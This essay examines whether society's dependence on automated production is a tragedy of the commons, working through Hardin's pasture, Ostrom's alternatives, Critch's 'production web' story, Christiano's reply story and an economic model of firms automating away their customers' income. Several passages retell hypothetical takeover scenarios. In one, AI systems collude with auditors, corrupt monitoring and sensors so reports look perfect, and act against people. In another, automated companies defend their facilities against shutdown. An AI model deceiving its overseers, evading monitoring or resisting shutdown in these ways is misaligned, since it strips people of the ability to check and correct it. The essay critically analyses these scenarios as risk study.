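# Whether societal dependence on automated production is a tragedy of the commons

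## What the claim says and what a tragedy of the commons requires

In a tragedy of the commons, each user gains by taking more of a shared resource, but the loss falls on all the users together, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had held back. The usual example is a pasture open to every herder in a village. Several writers on AI risk see something similar in the automation of work. They claim that competition pushes each firm to automate one stage of production after another, until society depends on AI systems that nobody chose to depend on and nobody can easily remove.

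The claim has five steps. First, a firm hands one stage of its work, such as scheduling deliveries, to software that is cheaper or faster than its staff. Its rivals then have to follow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that companies which keep strict human oversight will fall behind those willing to give it up, possibly to the point of becoming uncompetitive. Suppliers and infrastructure adapt next. In Andrew Critch's story of the "production web" in *TASRA* (2023), automated companies prefer to trade with one another because the deals close faster. The old way of working then disappears as experienced staff leave and nobody trains successors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a scenario in which people no longer know how to run their own civilisation. Finally, society cannot go back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares this end state to the power grid,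 which no country could shut off without immense harm.

These are forecasts, and each step needs its own evidence. For example, a shop can install self-service tills and still keep its cashiers for years. The last step is also a matter of degree. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the test is whether people can reverse a delegation in practice, because an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but no workable alternative to it. The paper adds that independent backup systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures make a delegation easier to reverse.

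So far this describes a ratchet. Calling it a tragedy also requires arguing that everyone would have been better off if all the firms had automated less.

### Hardin's pasture

In 1832 the Oxford political economist William Forster Lloyd asked why cattle on common land were so "puny and stunted", according to Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the Commons*. The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) took up Lloyd's answer and named it in *Tragedy of the Commons*. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. All the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so the herder who added the animal bears only a fraction of the –1 loss.

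In a made-up example, ten herders share a pasture that is already full. An extra animal earns its owner 1.0 but destroys grazing worth 1.5, so each of the ten loses 0.15 and the owner comes out 0.85 ahead. Each animal the others add takes 0.15 from the owner whether or not the owner adds one too. Adding an animal is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do. But if all ten add one, each earns 1.0, loses 1.5 (ten shares of 0.15), and ends up 0.5 worse off than before.

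In general, with *n* herders, a private gain *g* and a total damage *d*, the tragedy requires

*d*/*n* < *g* < *d*.

If the left half of the inequality holds, each herder has a reason to add an animal, but the herders end up worse off together only if the right half holds too. If the extra animal destroyed only 0.8 of grazing, all ten herders would still add one, and each would be 0.2 richer. The pasture would look just as crowded, but there would be no tragedy. Hardin's own figures, read literally, leave the herders almost exactly where they started, so the size of the damage has to be measured on the pasture itself. Similarly, the fact that every firm in an industry has bought the same machine is evidence for the left half of the inequality, but it isn't evidence for or against the right half.

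Hardin saw private property and coercive laws and taxes as the two solutions. In the example, a tax equal to the 1.35 of damage to the other nine herders would turn the owner's gain of 0.85 into a loss of 0.5.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who received the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, spent much of her career showing that there are other solutions. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, object that Hardin treated resource users as trapped, when many groups, including herders, have written and enforced their own rules. In Maine, for example, lobster fishers developed formal and informal rules that shaped state law, and compliance is very high, though Dietz and colleagues add that the rules probably do not explain the sharp rise in catches after 1986. By contrast, the state's inshore ground fishery deteriorated under rules imposed from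 above and based on models the fishers did not believe. Restraint can also work globally. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the build-up of ozone-destroying chemicals slowed and then levelled off.

Five circumstances make such success more likely, on their account:

- People can monitor the resource and its use cheaply.
- The resource, the users, the technology and the wider economy change at a moderate pace.
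- Users meet often, face to face, in networks dense enough for trust to grow.
- They can keep outsiders out at low cost.
- They support the monitoring and enforcement themselves.

Few settings meet all five conditions. Firms that compete by automating seem unlikely to meet at least two, since AI changes quickly and a new company with hardly any staff can enter the market at any time. How easy monitoring is depends on the resource. A regulator can count trainees or backup generators, but has no measure of a society's ability to steer its own production.

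### Coordination failure, lock-in and dependence

Some bad outcomes can be fixed without enforcement. Suppose each of ten firms can use an automated repair service, worth 2 to it whatever the others do, or a human one, worth 3. The human service stays open only if at least six firms use it, and a firm that relies on it after it closes gets nothing. Once all ten use the automated service, no firm will switch back alone, because it would give up 2 and get nothing. If all ten switched back together, each would get 3 and none would want to leave. This is a coordination failure, which a believable promise to switch together would end.

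Promising restraint does not help on the pasture, because a herder still gains 0.85 by breaking the promise. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches the same result for firms whose layoffs destroy the demand they all depend on. In its model, automating is each firm's dominant strategy, so no voluntary agreement is self-enforcing.

The repair service is also an example of what economists call lock-in. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) starts from Brian Arthur's work on technologies that become harder to displace as more people adopt them, and argues that habits of delegating to AI can likewise become self-sustaining norms that leave the group worse off. The full claim about automation may well combine a tragedy of the commons, which makes society dependent, with a coordination failure, which keeps it dependent. In that case, a tax on automation might have prevented the dependence,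 but once the human service has closed, somebody has to reopen it and bring back enough customers at the same time.

Dependence is a separate condition, in which losing a system would do a society far more harm than lacking it did before anyone adopted it. Modern societies depend on electricity in this sense. A hospital that loses power today is in far worse trouble than a hospital of 1850 that never had any, yet hardly anyone concludes that electrification was a mistake. The power-grid comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore illustrates how hard a system can be to remove, but it is also a case where most people are glad to have the system.

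Dependence is harmful when the loss it causes is larger than the benefit, and it becomes a commons problem when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a firm saves 10 a year by dismissing the crew who could run its plant by hand, and each year there is a 1% chance that the automated system fails. If a failure would cost 500 and the firm would bear all of it, the expected loss is 5 a year, so dismissing the crew is sensible. If a failure would instead cost 2,000, with 100 falling on the firm and the rest on customers and neighbouring businesses, the firm's expected loss is only 1 a year. It still dismisses the crew, even though the total expected loss is 20 a year for a saving of 10. The plant is equally dependent on automation in both cases, but only the second involves an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides.

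### Five questions to put to a case

These distinctions can be reduced to five questions about any case of automation. The questions overlap with the five conditions for a "structural tragedy" that Dasdan (2025) sets out in his working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He applies the conditions to long working hours and the race to build AI, but not to dependence on automation.

| Question about the case | Closest condition in Dasdan |
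|---|---|
| Which shared resource do the firms use up? | One player's choice harms the others |
| Is automating a dominant strategy? | Defecting pays more, whatever the others do |
| Would all be better off with less of it? | Every player prefers universal restraint to universal defection |
| Who could enforce restraint? | Structural barriers prevent enforcement |
| What is the reversal cost? | None |

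Dasdan's remaining condition, that several independent parties decide, holds in any market with more than one firm. The empty cell in the table is the important one because nothing in his basic game becomes harder to undo over time. Restraint would therefore work as well in year twenty as in year one, whereas the claim about dependence is that it would work less well by then.

His central theorem has two directions. In one, if defecting (taking the advantage instead of holding back) is dominant for every player, then universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which nobody gains by changing course alone. Universal defection is worse for everyone if every player prefers universal restraint, and it lasts if nothing can enforce restraint. This direction is sound, though its conditions come close to assuming the conclusion.

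The other direction, that all five conditions are necessary, fails for dominance. Dasdan argues that without it other equilibria become possible, but possible is weaker than certain. Here is a counterexample with two firms, the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Follower keeps its people | Follower automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader keeps its people** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Leader automates** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

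In either column, the leader does better by automating. The follower would rather keep its people if the leader keeps its own, and automates only because the leader has. The only equilibrium gives them 2 and 1, when they could have had 3 each. This is close to the claim's idea that rivals "must follow". A case can therefore be tragic even if automating is dominant for only some of the firms, and a rule binding the leader alone might be enough to prevent it.

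Dasdan slips in the opposite direction when he counts bank runs among the cases that meet all five conditions. By his own description, a depositor gains from withdrawing if others might withdraw. That makes a bank run a coordination failure, which is why deposit insurance works so well against it.

When productivity rises, each firm can cut working hours and keep output steady, or keep hours and expand. Expansion is dominant only if the extra market share is worth more than the saved wages. Dasdan assumes that it is, based on historical studies in which firms usually expanded, and his argument about working hours depends heavily on this assumption. His equations can be applied to ten equal firms that divide a fixed total of 1,000 by market share when productivity doubles. If each firm's full wage bill is 80, expanding is dominant, and each ends with 20, compared with 60 if all had cut their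 hours. If the wage bill is 100, expanding is no longer dominant, because a firm whose nine rivals have all expanded ends with 2.6 if it cuts its hours and 0 if it expands.

A second assumption is that the firms' total revenue is fixed. If they double their output, buyers get twice the goods for the same money, but the calculation leaves out that gain. Dasdan places consumers outside his scope, remarking that they are largely the same people as the workers. That omission would be serious for automation, because cheaper goods are most of the case in its favour, so any test of whether all would be better off with less of it has to include customers.

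Third, Dasdan argues for the barriers to enforcement from the literature and does not derive them. One barrier is that antitrust law in most jurisdictions forbids competing firms to coordinate as the Maine lobster fishers do. Governments can still act. Germans work about 1,350 hours a year and Americans about 1,800, which he reads as a partial, costly and eroding success for European labour rules. Even so, the 450-hour difference suggests treating enforcement as a matter of degree.

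### Candidate resources and counterarguments

Four things could be the shared resource that automating firms use up. The first is customers' income, because when a firm saves on wages, its own and other firms' customers have less to spend. The second is human skill, which every firm draws on when it hires experienced people and which declines if too few firms train beginners. The third is spare capacity, meaning the people, equipment and second suppliers that can take over when an automated system fails but look like waste while it works. The fourth and vaguest is people's ability to steer and stop production, which may shrink a little each time a firm removes a person who could have said no.

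There are three counterarguments to the claim. The first, incremental control, is that people can inspect, correct and limit automation at each step, so no single step commits them to the end state. The second, institutional friction, is that contracts, laws, liability, habits and the cost of reorganising work slow or stop automation. Third, some economists expect that bottleneck sectors, which are hard to automate but essential to the rest of the economy, will keep human work necessary however far automation goes elsewhere.

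## The production web: a story of companies that automate until nobody can stop them

The fullest version of the claim is a fictional story that Critch, a mathematician and former algorithmic stock trader, published online on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that many companies and AI systems share power, with none in control. Critch wanted to show how AI could lead to human extinction without any single person, company or machine causing it. The story is a thought experiment, so it can show how the steps might fit together but gives no evidence of how likely they are.

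The story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", software that analyzes a company's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff almost without them, and can even settle conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at several levels, sometimes even the chief executive. Companies that keep people in these roles fall behind.

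The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy. "Precision manufacturers" join them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Critch calls this network the production web, and together its firms need nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops an engineering version of the assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payoffs. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described something similar in 2016 as an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that run without people and gradually stop taking account of what people value.

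Nobody steps in, because people live well on plentiful, very cheap goods. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to purely digital currencies, leaving auditors without a paper trail. Antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, people depend on the companies' facilities for their basic needs, and those facilities are well defended. The companies then produce less and less for people, and eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

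"Well defended" adds a major obstacle to a shutdown, beyond dependence. People also depend on the electricity grid for basic needs, but no grid is defended by force against its owners. Critch's ending relies on both dependence, which makes a shutdown extremely harmful, and armed defence, which could make it impossible.

### Why the order does not matter to Critch

Critch tells several versions of the story. In version 1a, summarised above, software replaces managers first and engineers later. Version 1b starts with a coding assistant that replaces engineers, and one of the automated companies later develops the management software. Version 1c changes what banks and governments do. Some banks automate and keep the companies as customers, while governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives benefit society. Other countries then attract the companies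 with looser rules, and those countries' economies boom. Strict countries have to relax their rules or lose importance. When people finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The ending is the same each time. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whichever people or companies carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the production web, competition keeps companies moving towards the same outcome by rewarding faster production wherever it appears. Correcting or closing one company would therefore achieve little, because another would take its place. Critch wants people to make each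 AI system safer, but he thinks they also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

The variations show less than they seem to because they change the order of events but not the strength of the pressure. A reviewer of Critch's post objected that nearly all his scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, even though big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object to automation. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could fix most of these problems.

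Some of that work appears in a later retelling in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), about a steelmaker whose purchasing software asks hundreds of suppliers for quotes. Automated suppliers answer in seconds and human-run ones in hours or days, so within months the software buys only from automated suppliers. Restraint then fails at three levels. A chief executive who insists on human approval loses deals, and the shareholders revolt. Companies leave a country that requires human oversight, and an international agreement collapses because any country that cheats gains a decisive advantage. In the end, automated systems run electricity, water and food distribution, and switching them off would cause immediate collapse.

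The story's detail makes it easier to follow but also gives readers more to doubt. Steelmakers buy much of their ore under long-term contracts, where getting a quote a few hours sooner is worth little. A stock trader can lose money from a delay of milliseconds. The pressure to remove people probably varies widely between kinds of business, but a production web requires strong pressure in all the industries that people cannot live without.

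### The argument under the post

In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment (how closely a system's behaviour matches what the people it works for want), thought the story described ordinary misalignment. In her reading, the management assistants were failing their owners. She contrasted this with a tragedy of the commons among the AIs, in which each AI serves its own user but the systems interact inefficiently. Critch replied that he had meant the tragedy of the commons.

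Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, did not see how the story could reach its ending that way. He argued that an automated firm that served its shareholders would also trade at full speed and produce as efficiently as possible. It would then give the proceeds to its shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean water. He asked why the firm would stop doing this, and why its automated chief executive would not explain the danger to the board if the firm saw disaster coming.

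Critch answered that the board would already have given up most of those conversations. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly and the board corrects it. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board drops some, and later more. The software may warn that its decisions will drift further from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle.

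The boards in Critch's story can inspect and correct the software at every step. Nobody has deceived them, and they could bring back the check-ins next quarter. They still give up the check-ins one at a time, because each has become too expensive to keep. This is the story's most direct challenge to incremental control.

A board might wish its rivals would stop automating in either a coordination failure or a tragedy of the commons. It is a coordination failure if each board would keep its check-ins as long as its rivals kept theirs, and a tragedy if each would drop them regardless. Critch means a tragedy, since he compares the outcome to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. But the story is also consistent with a coordination failure.

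Christiano was not persuaded that such a chief executive was "highly aligned", as Critch had put it. He considered software that keeps a board happy from day to day while moving away from what it really wants a standard example of misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if errors compound and nobody corrects them along the way. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work a check-in takes. If one team can do it in a couple of days, the software is only slightly off course and the board is giving up something easy. If it takes a large part of the effort spent training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

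They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after human values in a competitive economy. Christiano thought the cost was very small. Suppose people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%, spending five times as large a share as everyone else. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the person's wealth would grow about 6,900-fold over that time, and their share would fall by only about 31%.

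Critch agreed that preserving human values would be only a tiny disadvantage in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could bring a real advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture that cares only about efficiency makes the whole culture more productive, and the other has to allow such a subculture too. No single step is large enough to alarm a regulator. Christiano asked why the efficient subculture should get ahead at all, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. Critch replied that the fastest and simplest parts of each institution would cooperate well with their counterparts elsewhere. Christiano applied this to widget makers in the United States and China. An American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose business, so he saw no reason for the two industries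 to cooperate better than the two countries.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but his savings example doesn't fit every kind of competition. A person who saves a little less keeps most of their share, whereas a supplier that answers too late can lose the whole contract. Depending on the industry, human oversight might reduce a firm's profits by a few per cent or make it lose all of its customers, and neither side had evidence about which was more common.

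Kosoy argued that good alignment could also help with the bargaining. Owners could ask their AI systems to design more cooperative ones, and a system would have reason to become cooperative if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same. This works if the cooperation is conditional, because a firm that promises to hold back only when it can verify that its rivals are doing so loses nothing if they refuse. Such promises would turn the tragedy of the commons into a coordination failure, which is much easier to fix, although competition authorities would have to permit them.

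Governments were the other possible restraint. Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, noted that by his figures the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China made up about two-fifths of the world economy. These governments regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He thought that if their AI advisers were honest about the danger, they could negotiate a way to avoid it. He still considered competition the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

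Critch personally estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between cultures. By 2024, according to a passage quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, his own estimate included an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

In the discussion, Critch accepted that the firms in his story were misaligned in Christiano's sense, and said he should have been clearer that he was describing a failure to bargain. Christiano accepted that well-aligned systems do not automatically bargain well. Critch also agreed with Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter, that the story would stop being plausible if either the alignment failure or the coordination failure became much less severe. Critch and Christiano never agreed on where the advantage of ignoring human values would come from, or on how reliable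 companies would want AI to be before using it. Critch expected companies to accept systems that were reliable enough for their own stakeholders, even if they were not safe for everyone else.

Shah's point matters most to the claim that dependence is a tragedy of the commons. Competition can push every firm to automate, but if the automated firms keep serving their owners and customers well, the economy may end up both dependent on automation and better off.

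### Christiano's story of an automated economy

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published his own story. In it, AI systems run factories, warehouses and shipping, and then design and finance new factories. People can no longer follow the systems' reasoning, so they judge them by results, such as whether shareholders get paid and cities survive simulated wars.

In the early scandals, an AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications make it look as if all is well. People respond sensibly each time. They penalise fraud when they discover it, audit the auditors and install more cameras and sensors, and these fixes work for years.

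Eventually the monitoring itself becomes too complicated for anyone to understand. AI systems built the sensors and the communications that carry the data, and they have learned to make sure that nobody reports a problem. When they act against people, they seize or destroy the sensors, and every report still looks perfect.

People in Christiano's story add controls after automating, much as stock exchanges have done in reality, and the controls fail only at the very end. Society therefore loses control despite adding checks, whereas the boards in Critch's story lose it by giving them up. Competition matters in both stories, but in Christiano's it is mainly between countries. People there know for a long time how to shut the system down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

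Christiano did not offer the story as his main forecast. He made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It is most useful here as a warning that a long run of successful corrections would look the same whether control was secure or about to fail, unless people could check without relying on the systems themselves.

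### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the same worry from companies to governments and culture. It starts from two reasons why institutions serve people. People deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need human labour. Production in the United States still relies mostly on people as workers and consumers. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

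States also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. The paper links public schooling and wider political rights partly to these needs. It compares a future AI-funded government to today's "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the security services, governments would lose many of their practical reasons to keep citizens satisfied.

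The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because automated businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

This answers the question about shareholders better than Critch did. Shares have value only while courts and governments uphold them. The owners of a company that served them perfectly could still lose out if the state that protects their property no longer needed them. The paper also cites Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth, as the English landed aristocracy found when industrial entrepreneurs overtook them. The comparison fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. The aristocracy had put their wealth in land rather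 than factories, and many lost influence, but they did not starve.

One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. According to the paper, earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people necessary for the rest, whereas AI could compete with them at nearly all cognitive work. Another objection is that people would notice the danger and organise against it. The paper argues that this may not be enough, because companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on influencing politics and public opinion.

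Checks and balances might let one healthy institution correct another, since states regulate markets, and voters and the press influence states. But the paper argues that companies can also influence states and the public, as tobacco companies did for decades by shaping both policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also shift the problem to another institution. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but the government now has economic power over them and no longer relies on their taxes.

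*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual scenarios, including this one, bring the economy and politics into a debate that had mostly been about technology, but do not explain in enough detail how those domains work. The criticism is fair. The paper being criticised does not specify, for example, how much less responsive a government becomes when its need for labour falls by a tenth. Rich democracies still spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work for pay, although pensioners do vote and younger people expect to be pensioners one day. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, though it was one before it found the oil. Both cases suggest that deliberate influence can survive without much need for people's labour, at least where institutions are already strong. The criticised paper lists the tipping points beyond which human influence collapses as an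 open research question.

They suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue, but expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more such a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it alone may lose influence to those that do not.

### The five questions

The firms in Critch's story use up a shared resource, which is people's ability to steer and stop production. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this more precise by distinguishing dependence from disempowerment. People can rely heavily on AI and still be able to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. They are permanently disempowered only when they have lost that influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

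The number of people who still sign off on decisions would be a poor measure of this ability. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, people have lost some of their ability to steer even though a person is still involved in every decision.

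The resource may also run out suddenly, unlike grass on a pasture. Suppose 100 firms supply a country's food, and the country could survive switching off the automated ones as long as people still ran 30. The first 70 firms to automate do no damage to the country's ability to stop, but the 71st destroys it. If that loss is worth 10,000, spread equally over the firms, and automating gains a firm 10, the 71st firm would lose 100 and would not automate if it knew its position. But a firm that sees only a 1-in-20 chance of being the 71st expects to lose 5, so it automates. The expected loss to all the firms together is 500, so uncertainty about the threshold is enough to create the tragedy.

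Critch assumes that automating is a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays whatever other companies do. In his story, companies that refuse fall behind, and he never considers one that does well by keeping its managers. Robot adoption in French factories provides some real evidence on what happens to firms whose rivals automate.

**Would everyone be better off with less automation?** By the end of the story they clearly would, because everyone dies. But people get richer for most of the story, and freezing automation at the start would have left them much poorer. The cooperative optimum, the level the firms would choose together, might well be extensive automation with the board check-ins kept in place. And if Christiano is right that well-aligned firms would keep serving their shareholders, the harm might never happen.

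Boards cannot easily agree with their competitors to limit automation, and version 1c shows how countries with loose rules could undermine strict ones. Shulman's handful of great powers is the most credible enforcer anyone proposed. They might not need to stop automation everywhere. In the food example, a government would need to keep only 30 of the 100 firms under human management, although it would probably have to subsidise them because they would compete with 70 cheaper rivals.

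Critch gives no figures, but automation clearly becomes harder to reverse over time. Early on, a company could rehire its managers. Later, it would need suppliers willing to deal with human negotiators and banks that still worked at human speed. In 1c, people call for a shutdown only once it would mean civil war. They had little reason to ask earlier, when it would have been easier, because the companies were giving them better and cheaper goods and had not yet harmed anyone.

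## The AI Layoff Trap: a model in which firms automate away their customers' income

Critch assumed that a company gains by automating, whatever its rivals do. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, which first appeared in March 2026, Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University derive this from a small economic model. In their model, the shared resource is customers' income, because the workers a firm replaces are also customers of every firm in its market.

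### How the model works

The model has *N* firms that sell the same product. Each has the same number of tasks, and at first a worker does each task for a wage *w*. AI can do a task for *c*, which saves the firm *s* = *w* − *c*. Each firm chooses what share *α* of its tasks to automate. AI gets harder to integrate as a firm automates more, so the next task costs an extra *kα*, which rises from almost nothing for the first task to *k* for the last.

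Workers who lose a task recover a fraction *η* of the wage, for example through a new job or unemployment benefit. They spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the product these firms sell. Each automated task therefore reduces the market's total sales by

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

In the basic model, AI and people produce the same amount per task, so every firm's output stays the same and the firms share total sales equally. A firm that automates another task bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest.

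The firm's own gain from automating one more task is *s* − *kα* − *ℓ*/*N*. It keeps automating until that gain falls to zero, which happens at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss *ℓ* and stop at the cooperative optimum,

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The gap between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. A monopolist has no gap, because it bears all the lost sales itself.

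Suppose ten firms pay a wage of 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, and *k* is 1. Displaced workers recover 30% of their wages, and workers spend half their income in this market. Then *s* is 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. The firm that automates bears a tenth of *ℓ*, or 0.035. Each firm therefore automates 66.5% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for the ten firms jointly.

The table below gives the change in one firm's profit for each combination of choices, compared with a market with no automation. The figures are averaged over all the firm's tasks.

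| | Nine rivals automate 35% | Nine rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| **Firm automates 66.5%** | 0.111 | 0.012 |

In either column, the firm earns about 0.050 more by automating 66.5%. This is a dominant strategy because the firm's own choice cannot change how much its rivals' automation lowers its sales. If all ten firms stopped at 35%, each would gain 0.061, but they all automate 66.5% and each gains 0.012. A firm that stops at 35% alone loses 0.038, because its nine rivals' automation still lowers its sales and it saves less on wages than they do.

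Hardin's inequality applies here task by task. Automating each of the first 35% of tasks saves the firms more in total than it loses them in sales. Between 35% and 66.5%, automating a task still pays for the firm that does it but costs the ten firms together more than it saves. Beyond 66.5%, integration is too expensive for any firm to automate. The tragedy is therefore confined to the middle range of tasks, and the model does not support a case against automation in general.

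The cooperative optimum is based only on profits. In the example, workers' income falls to 75.5% of its original level if firms stop automating at 35%, and to about 53% if they continue to 66.5%. Both owners and workers would gain if firms moved back from 66.5% to 35%, but workers would be even better off with no automation. A planner who valued a unit of workers' income only half as much as a unit of profit would still choose no automation.

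Firms in the example still end up slightly richer than before AI arrived. But if displaced workers recover none of their lost income, *ℓ* rises to 0.5, firms automate 65% of their tasks, and each firm ends up 0.081 below where it started.

### More competitors and better AI

More competition widens the gap because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales lost to its own automation. Each firm automates 52.5% of its tasks when there are two firms, 66.5% when there are ten, and just under 70% when there are a hundred, while the cooperative optimum stays at 35%. Most of the increase comes from the first few competitors.

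New firms entering the market do not correct this, and may make it worse by dividing sales further. Falk and Tsoukalas find one exception, when integration costs nothing. If one more competitor would lead the whole market to automate and eliminate the newcomer's profit, nobody enters. The existing firms keep their staff and earn comfortable profits because the threat of automation keeps competitors out.

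If AI only becomes cheaper, both rates rise together and the gap stays the same. At a cost of 0.2 per task, firms would automate 76.5% of their tasks and the joint optimum would be 45%. The gap widens if AI produces more per task than a person does, because a firm can then also take sales from its rivals by automating further. Suppose AI produces 10% more, and buyers whose income does not come from these firms' wages spend 1 for every task in the market. The firms then automate about 77% of their tasks, while their joint optimum is still 35%. None of them gains market share, since all ten automate to the same extent.

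Falk and Tsoukalas call this an arms race, but in the basic model a firm is not responding to its rivals' automation. It would choose 66.5% even if none of them automated. The claim that rivals "have to follow" needs another mechanism, and Chen (2026) proposes one in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. When layoffs reduce demand, profit margins shrink, and firms respond by automating faster, which reduces demand again. This spiral slows or never starts if new kinds of work absorb the displaced workers, but it becomes explosive if AI improves fast enough.

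Chen describes the model as a stress test, not a forecast. Its threshold for an explosive spiral needs a better proof, because in the main text's formula faster displacement makes the economy more stable, the opposite of what Chen concludes from it. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would turn the firms' separate decisions in Falk and Tsoukalas's model into a real race.

The political writer John Ganz (2026) writes in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* that the model restates Marx's idea that competition forces each firm to do things that make sense for its own survival but undermine the conditions all firms need.

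### What closes the gap

Most of the usual proposals for helping displaced workers barely change how much firms automate in the example.

| Measure | Average share automated | Best share for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Retraining raises recovered wages from 30% to 65% | 68% | 52.5% |
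| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 59.5% | 35% |
| Tax of 0.315 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises everyone's spending by the same amount, whether or not they have lost work. Firms sell more, but automating another task still costs them as much in lost sales as before, so they automate just as much. A tax on profits doesn't change how much they automate either. If the government takes 30% of a firm's profit, the level of automation that was most profitable before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

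This result depends on how Falk and Tsoukalas define a basic income. A payment only to people who had lost work would raise *η* and shrink the gap. They also expect a basic income funded by taxing profits to replace an automation tax as the natural remedy if AI becomes so cheap that even the firms' joint optimum is full automation. There would then be no excess automation for the tax to correct, but workers would still have lost their wages.

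Giving workers a share of the profits reduces automation a little, since they spend part of it in the market. Even if they received all the profits, automation would fall by only three percentage points. No firm would offer this voluntarily, because it would get back only 0.05 in extra sales for each unit of profit it gave away.

Retraining halves the gap, mostly by raising the joint optimum, because automation does less harm when displaced workers find decent jobs. If workers recovered their full wages, the gap would disappear, with automation at 70%. If they moved into better-paid jobs, *ℓ* would turn negative and firms would automate too little, since most of the extra spending would go to their rivals. The government should then subsidise automation. A regulator therefore has to know whether *η* is above or below 1 before choosing between a tax and a subsidy.

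A voluntary agreement has the same problem that defeats Critch's boards. If five of the ten firms agree to maximise their joint profit, they cut automation to 52.5% of their tasks and each gains 0.021, while the five outsiders keep automating 66.5% and each gains 0.036. A member that secretly broke the agreement would gain 0.031, and the other members would struggle to detect it because firms cannot easily see how much of a rival's work is automated.

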